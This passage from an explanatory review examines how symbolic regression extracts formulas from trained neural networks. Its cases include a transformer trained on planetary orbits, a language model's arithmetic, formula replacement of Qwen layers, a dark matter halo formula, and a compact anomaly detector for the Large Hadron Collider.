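| Quantity | True formula | Extracted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Energy on a spring | ½v² + ½x² | v² + x² |
| Energy with an added quartic term | ½v² + ½x² + ¼x⁴ | v² + x² + 0.513x⁴ |
| Energy with an added exponential | ½v² + ½x² + e^(x+1) | v² + x² + e^(x+1.684) |
| Angular momentum | x₁v₂ − x₂v₁ | x₂v₁ − x₁v₂ |
| Spacetime interval | t² − x₁² − x₂² − x₃² | x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − t² |

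The extracted energies are about twice the true ones. In the third row, doubling the exponential is the same as adding ln 2, or 0.693, to its exponent, so the exact constant would be 1.693. All twelve formulas that Patel and Wetzel list have the right form, apart from a change of scale or sign and small errors in the constants. The largest case, the trace of a four-by-four matrix, had 16 inputs.

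This is a looser standard than exact recovery, because it allows any invertible function instead of only a linear one. The gradients alone can't distinguish the energy of a mass on a spring from its square, so the choice between them depends on how the search penalizes longer formulas. This hardly matters for a conserved quantity, since the square of the energy is conserved too, but it would matter a great deal for a force law.

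The method also assumes that the hidden variable depends on only one quantity. If it depends on both p and q, its gradient mixes ∇p and ∇q in proportions that can vary from point to point, and it generally matches neither. The method also would not have helped with the mixed Lorenz variables, which already had simple formulas in terms of the ten measurements.

In some cases, researchers can use the training data to separate the quantities. Patel and Wetzel found that a network trained to recognise related matrices tended to learn the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. When they gave all the matrices in each training example the same trace, the trace no longer helped to tell the matrices apart, and the network learned the determinant instead.

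## What can be recovered when the constraints are missing or no simple law exists?

Most neural networks don't have pairwise messages, narrow layers or built-in physics, and most data don't follow a known short law. Symbolic regression still returns formulas in these cases, because it returns the best candidates it finds, even if they are poor. Such a formula may describe a law, behavior specific to one network, or little more than the sample used in the search.

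### Accurate orbits without a law of gravitation

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer, the general-purpose design behind current language models, learns Newtonian mechanics when it is trained to predict orbits. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each training sequence listed the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so the network could predict the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

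No part of a transformer has to compute a force, so Vafa and colleagues had no obvious component to distill. Instead, they fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on the new task of predicting forces. They first gave it 1 per cent of the true force vectors in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and ran PySR on the predictions with the two masses and the distance as inputs. The true law is m₁m₂/r², but PySR returned a different formula for each of five samples.

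| Sample | Extracted strength of the force, up to a constant factor | Variables in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/r + m₂) | r, m₂ |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | m₁ |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | m₁ |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | r, m₁ |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) | m₂ |

None of the formulas contains both masses, and three leave out the distance. In those three, the outer cosine acts on a number between −1 and 1, so its value lies between 0.54 and 1. The predicted force therefore varies by less than a factor of two, whereas the true force falls by a factor of 100 when a planet is ten times as far away.

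The formulas alone don't establish Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The paper's text describes one fine-tuned network applied to five samples, although a table caption describes a network fine-tuned to each. If there was only one network, the search was fitting the same function every time. The formulas could then differ because no short formula fitted that function well, and small differences between samples determined which poor fit the search selected.

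The researchers ran the same search on an oracle, a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The search recovered the correct law for all five samples, so it was able to find the law when the predictions were good.

The oracle had an advantage, because the transformer received only positions. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, and the simulations left out the pull between planets, so the mass could show up only as a slight motion of the sun. Jupiter moves our Sun by about 0.005 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), while each bin was about 0.014 units wide. Even a network that had learned Newton's laws could not have worked out most planets' masses from these data, so it could not have predicted the forces on them accurately. This may explain why a mass is missing from a formula, but not why a distance is. If mass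 and distance were unrelated, the best force predictions without the planet's mass would still have fallen as 1/r².

### Ellipses instead of forces

Predicting these orbits doesn't require computing forces. A single planet moves around a fixed sun in an ellipse, so a network could fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. Kepler described planetary motion this way, and for such data his description is as exact as Newton's.

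In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated which changes would lead a transformer to represent forces. They first examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, which stores a separate list of numbers for each coordinate bin. These lists start out random, so the network has to learn which bins are adjacent. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86, so Liu and colleagues gave their own networks continuous coordinates instead of bins.

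With continuous coordinates, though, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away, because the network uses each predicted position as an input for the next prediction and small errors build up. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With a well-chosen noise level, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

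These two changes didn't produce a precise representation of the force. As a third change, the researchers reduced the number of past positions available to the network from 100 to two. They then used linear probes, which predict a known quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal values, to look for the force and for the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse.

| Past positions | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
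|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough because Newton's law determines acceleration. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions must compute something equivalent to this last term. A network given 100 positions can average out the noise by fitting an ellipse to all of them.

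The same equation makes the probe result less surprising. Rearranged, it gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one. A linear probe can therefore find the force components, up to approximation error, in any accurate network that still carries its two inputs when it computes its output. The probe for the force's strength is more informative, because strength is not a linear function of the components.

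A successful probe also doesn't mean that symbolic regression would succeed. The probe can combine all the internal values in a layer, so it works even if each value mixes the force with unrelated information, as in a particle network with messages that are too wide. Liu and colleagues extracted no formula, and they acknowledge that probing requires knowing what to look for. Their data would not have yielded the full law of gravitation, because every orbit had the same sun and the planets had no masses.

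Shortening the context also made the predictions less accurate, so a researcher who chose the most accurate network would have chosen one that represented ellipses. In the particle tests, by contrast, a bottleneck reduced accuracy little or not at all.

### Formulas for a language model's arithmetic

Arithmetic has exact formulas, but a language model learns it from text and has no part reserved for it. Tan and colleagues therefore treated the whole of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as one function in the multiplication test described earlier. They did the same for adding three-digit numbers, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and counting the ones in a string of six binary digits.

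The correct formula was among the candidates for every task except counting, but the scoring rule never selected it. For addition, the selected formula appears to be x₀ plus x₁ times a factor close to 1, with small corrections that depend on both numbers (the printed version lacks the plus sign). As with multiplication, Tan and colleagues attribute the extra terms to systematic errors in a model that gets most answers right.

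That is a reasonable explanation, but the selected formulas are weak evidence for any particular error. The printed temperature formula is

1/((x − 168.86)(x − 129.65)) + x/(x − 51.87) + 33.79

At 100 °C, the formula gives about 36 °F instead of 212. A model that usually converts temperatures correctly can't be computing this, so either the formula is misprinted or the search selected a very poor fit. Researchers would need to check whether the extra terms predict the model's mistakes on new problems to establish that it makes a systematic error.

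The counting formula has similar defects. It uses only the first four of the six digits, and for a string of six zeros it gives about −4.8, which a language model is unlikely to answer. Tan and colleagues suggest that counting may be harder because transformers with finite precision can't, in general, count exactly in strings of any length, but that limit doesn't prevent a transformer from getting all 64 strings of six binary digits right. The researchers could also have listed the model's answers to all 64, which would have described its behaviour completely without a formula.

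### A bottleneck added after training

A language model's internal layers are much too wide to search directly for formulas. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, another small language model, has 28 layers, each with a feed-forward block that takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and reduces them to 1,536 again. Tan and colleagues replaced some of these blocks with formulas. They made the search possible with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They kept 32 directions for a block's input and eight for its output, so each block became eight formulas in at most 32 variables.

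They measured the damage by the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which reflects its uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The original model's perplexity was 10.79, and replacing one block with formulas raised it by 0.444.

Two controls help explain this increase. In one, the researchers compressed the block's input and output in the same way but kept the original block. In the other, they removed the block's computation.

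| Blocks changed | Formulas | Compression only | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 2 | 0.973 | 1.004 | 1.289 |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

For one to three blocks, compression alone did as much damage as compression and formulas together, so better formulas for the same 32 inputs and eight outputs would probably have helped little.

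In the single-block case, removing the block raised the perplexity by 0.565, and the formulas prevented only about a fifth of that increase. Some of this benefit may have come from the compression step instead. That step subtracts the average output and adds it back afterwards, so even useless formulas could have preserved the average. Replacing the block with its average output would separate the two effects, but this was not among the experiment's four conditions.

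The compression control becomes harder to interpret with more blocks. At ten blocks, it did more damage than removing the blocks. The original blocks had never received compressed inputs during training, so part of the damage probably comes from the unfamiliar inputs rather than the lost information. The formulas avoid this problem because the search fitted them to the compressed data.

Compression was the main difficulty in some layers, but not in the second, where the search for formulas failed even though it had the same number of variables as elsewhere. In that layer, compression alone raised the perplexity by 4.8, but adding the formulas raised it by 1,982.

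Principal component analysis is applied after training, when the information is already spread over many directions, whereas the bottleneck in a particle network makes the edge and node models learn to work with narrow messages from the start. Like pruning, principal component analysis can keep directions that vary a lot but hardly affect the output. Even if the selected directions contained everything important, they could still be mixtures of the variables that give the block's function a short formula, as the hidden variables were in the Lorenz test.

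Tan and colleagues wanted to make the model faster and smaller, so they didn't need readable formulas. Replacing one block increased speed by 2.4 per cent and saved 158 megabytes of memory. With up to four blocks replaced, their measurements support their claim that no similar model they compared was both faster and more accurate. They make this claim for up to seven blocks, but with five replaced, the model had the same perplexity as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 14.21, and was about 12 per cent slower.

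### A compact formula for dark matter

A network can also learn a narrow representation during training when nobody knows the law. Cranmer and colleagues studied a simulation of dark matter, the invisible material that makes up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe. It gathers in clumps called halos. The task was to predict each halo's overdensity,

δ = (ρ − ρ̄)/ρ̄

where ρ is the smoothed density of matter at the halo's centre and ρ̄ is the average density. The simulation contained 215,854 halos, and the graph network received their masses, positions and velocities. It passed messages between halos up to 50 distance units apart, where one unit is about three million light years.

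The messages had 100 components and an L1 penalty. After training, one component had a standard deviation of about 10⁻², while the other 99 were below 10⁻⁸. This separates the components much more clearly than an arbitrary cut-off would. The penalty on a component of the larger size adds only about 0.0001 to the training loss, so the penalty alone would hardly have stopped the network from using a second one that noticeably improved its predictions.

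Cranmer and colleagues fitted formulas to this component and to the node model, combined them and refitted the constants:

δ_i = C₁ + e_i/(C₂ + C₃M_i)

e_i = Σ_j (C₄ + M_j)/(C₅ + (C₆ r_ij)^C₇)

M_i is the mass of the halo, M_j is the mass of a neighbour and r_ij is the distance between them. For comparison, the researchers used a formula designed by hand, which adds up the masses of all neighbours within 20 units:

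δ_i = C₁ + (C₂ + C₃M_i) Σ_j M_j

The extracted formula had an average error of 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for the hand-made one and 0.421 for predicting the same value everywhere. It also had more freedom, with seven fitted constants compared with three in the hand-made formula.

With its fitted constants, the extracted formula is more like the hand-made one than it looks, because it also, in effect, adds up neighbours within a fixed radius. The exponent C₇ is 20.3, so a neighbour's weight is nearly constant up to a certain distance and then drops sharply. It falls from 89 per cent of its full value at 0.9 times that distance to 13 per cent at 1.1 times. A cutoff makes sense because the density being predicted is itself smoothed over a limited region. Unlike the hand-made formula, the extracted one counts each neighbour as a fixed amount plus its mass, and it has the halo's own mass in a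 denominator.

### Better predictions in dense regions

Cranmer and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure without the densest fifth of the halos, those with δ above 1. They obtained a formula of the same form, with refitted constants all within about 5 per cent of the earlier ones. They tested both the new network and the formula on the halos they had left out.

| Model | Error on the training data | Error on the densest halos |
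|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network was more accurate than the formula on data like its training data, but its error more than doubled on the dense halos, while the formula's rose by only a tenth. As in the Lorenz test, the ReLU network could only continue in straight lines beyond its training data. The formula has only seven constants, and its sum over neighbours still makes sense when there are more neighbours or heavier ones.

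The experiment is good evidence that the formula compresses the relationship into a form that generalises. But the experiment used only one simulation and one way of dividing the data, and Cranmer and colleagues don't report how the hand-made formula did on the dense halos. Another simple formula might have generalised as well.

None of these results can show that the formula is exact, because there is no known true formula to compare it with. The simulation's code contains the law of gravity, but no formula for overdensity in terms of nearby halos. An exact formula may not exist, because the density includes matter outside the halos, which the inputs don't describe. The same list of halos could therefore occur with different overdensities.

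The training errors also suggest that the formula isn't exact. The network's error was about a fifth lower than the formula's, so unless the network had memorised irregularities in the training data, it had learned something the formula leaves out. Finding the same form twice doesn't show that the formula is exact, since a good approximation can be just as stable as a law.

The form of the best formula also depends on which measurements the search can use, which is another reason for caution. When Cranmer and colleagues left out the masses in a second search, they obtained a similar formula with the relative speed of two halos in place of the neighbour's mass. Its error was 0.120, about the same as that of the hand-made formula, which does use mass. They suggest that speed stands in for mass because heavier halos pull matter towards them faster.

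### Is a short formula an explanation?

Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, object that researchers in this field often equate sparsity with interpretability. For example, they quote the paper that introduced the SINDy autoencoder, which calls its models "sparse and hence interpretable". They accept that preferring fewer terms can help mathematically when data are limited. But scientists also want to know why a relationship holds, and Rowan and Doostan argue that interpretability should mean understanding the mechanism. They think sparsity is sometimes no advantage, and they doubt that a discovery can be interpretable when researchers have little prior knowledge of the system.

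The dark matter formula illustrates the objection. For fixed neighbours, the extracted formula predicts a lower overdensity around a heavier halo, because M_i is in the denominator, while the hand-made formula predicts a higher one. Both are short and easy to read, but neither explains why the halo's own mass should have the effect it predicts. Cranmer and colleagues say the extracted formula captures a known relationship between halo mass and environment, but leave a detailed interpretation to later work.

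The best reply is that a short formula makes it easier to look for a mechanism, even though it doesn't supply one. The two formulas' disagreement about halo mass is easy to see, but it would have been much harder to notice in two networks with hundreds of thousands of weights. Astronomers can test the disagreement by comparing halos of different masses in similar surroundings. Kepler's ellipses also described planetary motion without explaining it, and they gave Newton a precise pattern to account for.

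In the particle networks, meaning also comes from the network's design, which treats each pair's interaction separately and adds up the effects. The sparsity penalty only helps to isolate the pairwise part. A formula for that part can then be compared with a force, which has a known role in mechanics. But much of the objection still holds, because researchers chose the design knowing that forces add up, and they recognised the result because they already knew the law.

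The objection matters less for exact recovery, because whether a formula has the same form as the true law is a mathematical question that doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the formula illuminating. The objection is more serious when the law is unknown, since the formula's shortness may then be the main reason to believe it means anything.

### When an approximation is the goal

Some researchers don't need an exact law or an explanation. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions per second, far too many to record, and electronic circuits have a few microseconds to decide which ones to keep. *Distillation of a Normalising Flow into a Compact Symbolic Expression* (Bollhalder, Canelli and colleagues, 2026) starts with a network of 2.6 million parameters that estimates how probable a collision is under known physics, so that improbable ones can be flagged as anomalies.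 The paper distills the network's scores into a formula that uses 30 of the 57 measurements and contains 577 operations.

No one could understand a formula that long as a law, but a programmable chip can evaluate it in 42.8 billionths of a second. Bollhalder and colleagues chose its length by checking how often formulas of different sizes selected the same ordinary collisions as the network. For the rarest collisions, agreement improved until the formulas reached roughly 600 operations. They report that the final formula is as good as the network at distinguishing ordinary collisions from four simulated kinds of new physics, none of which they used in training.
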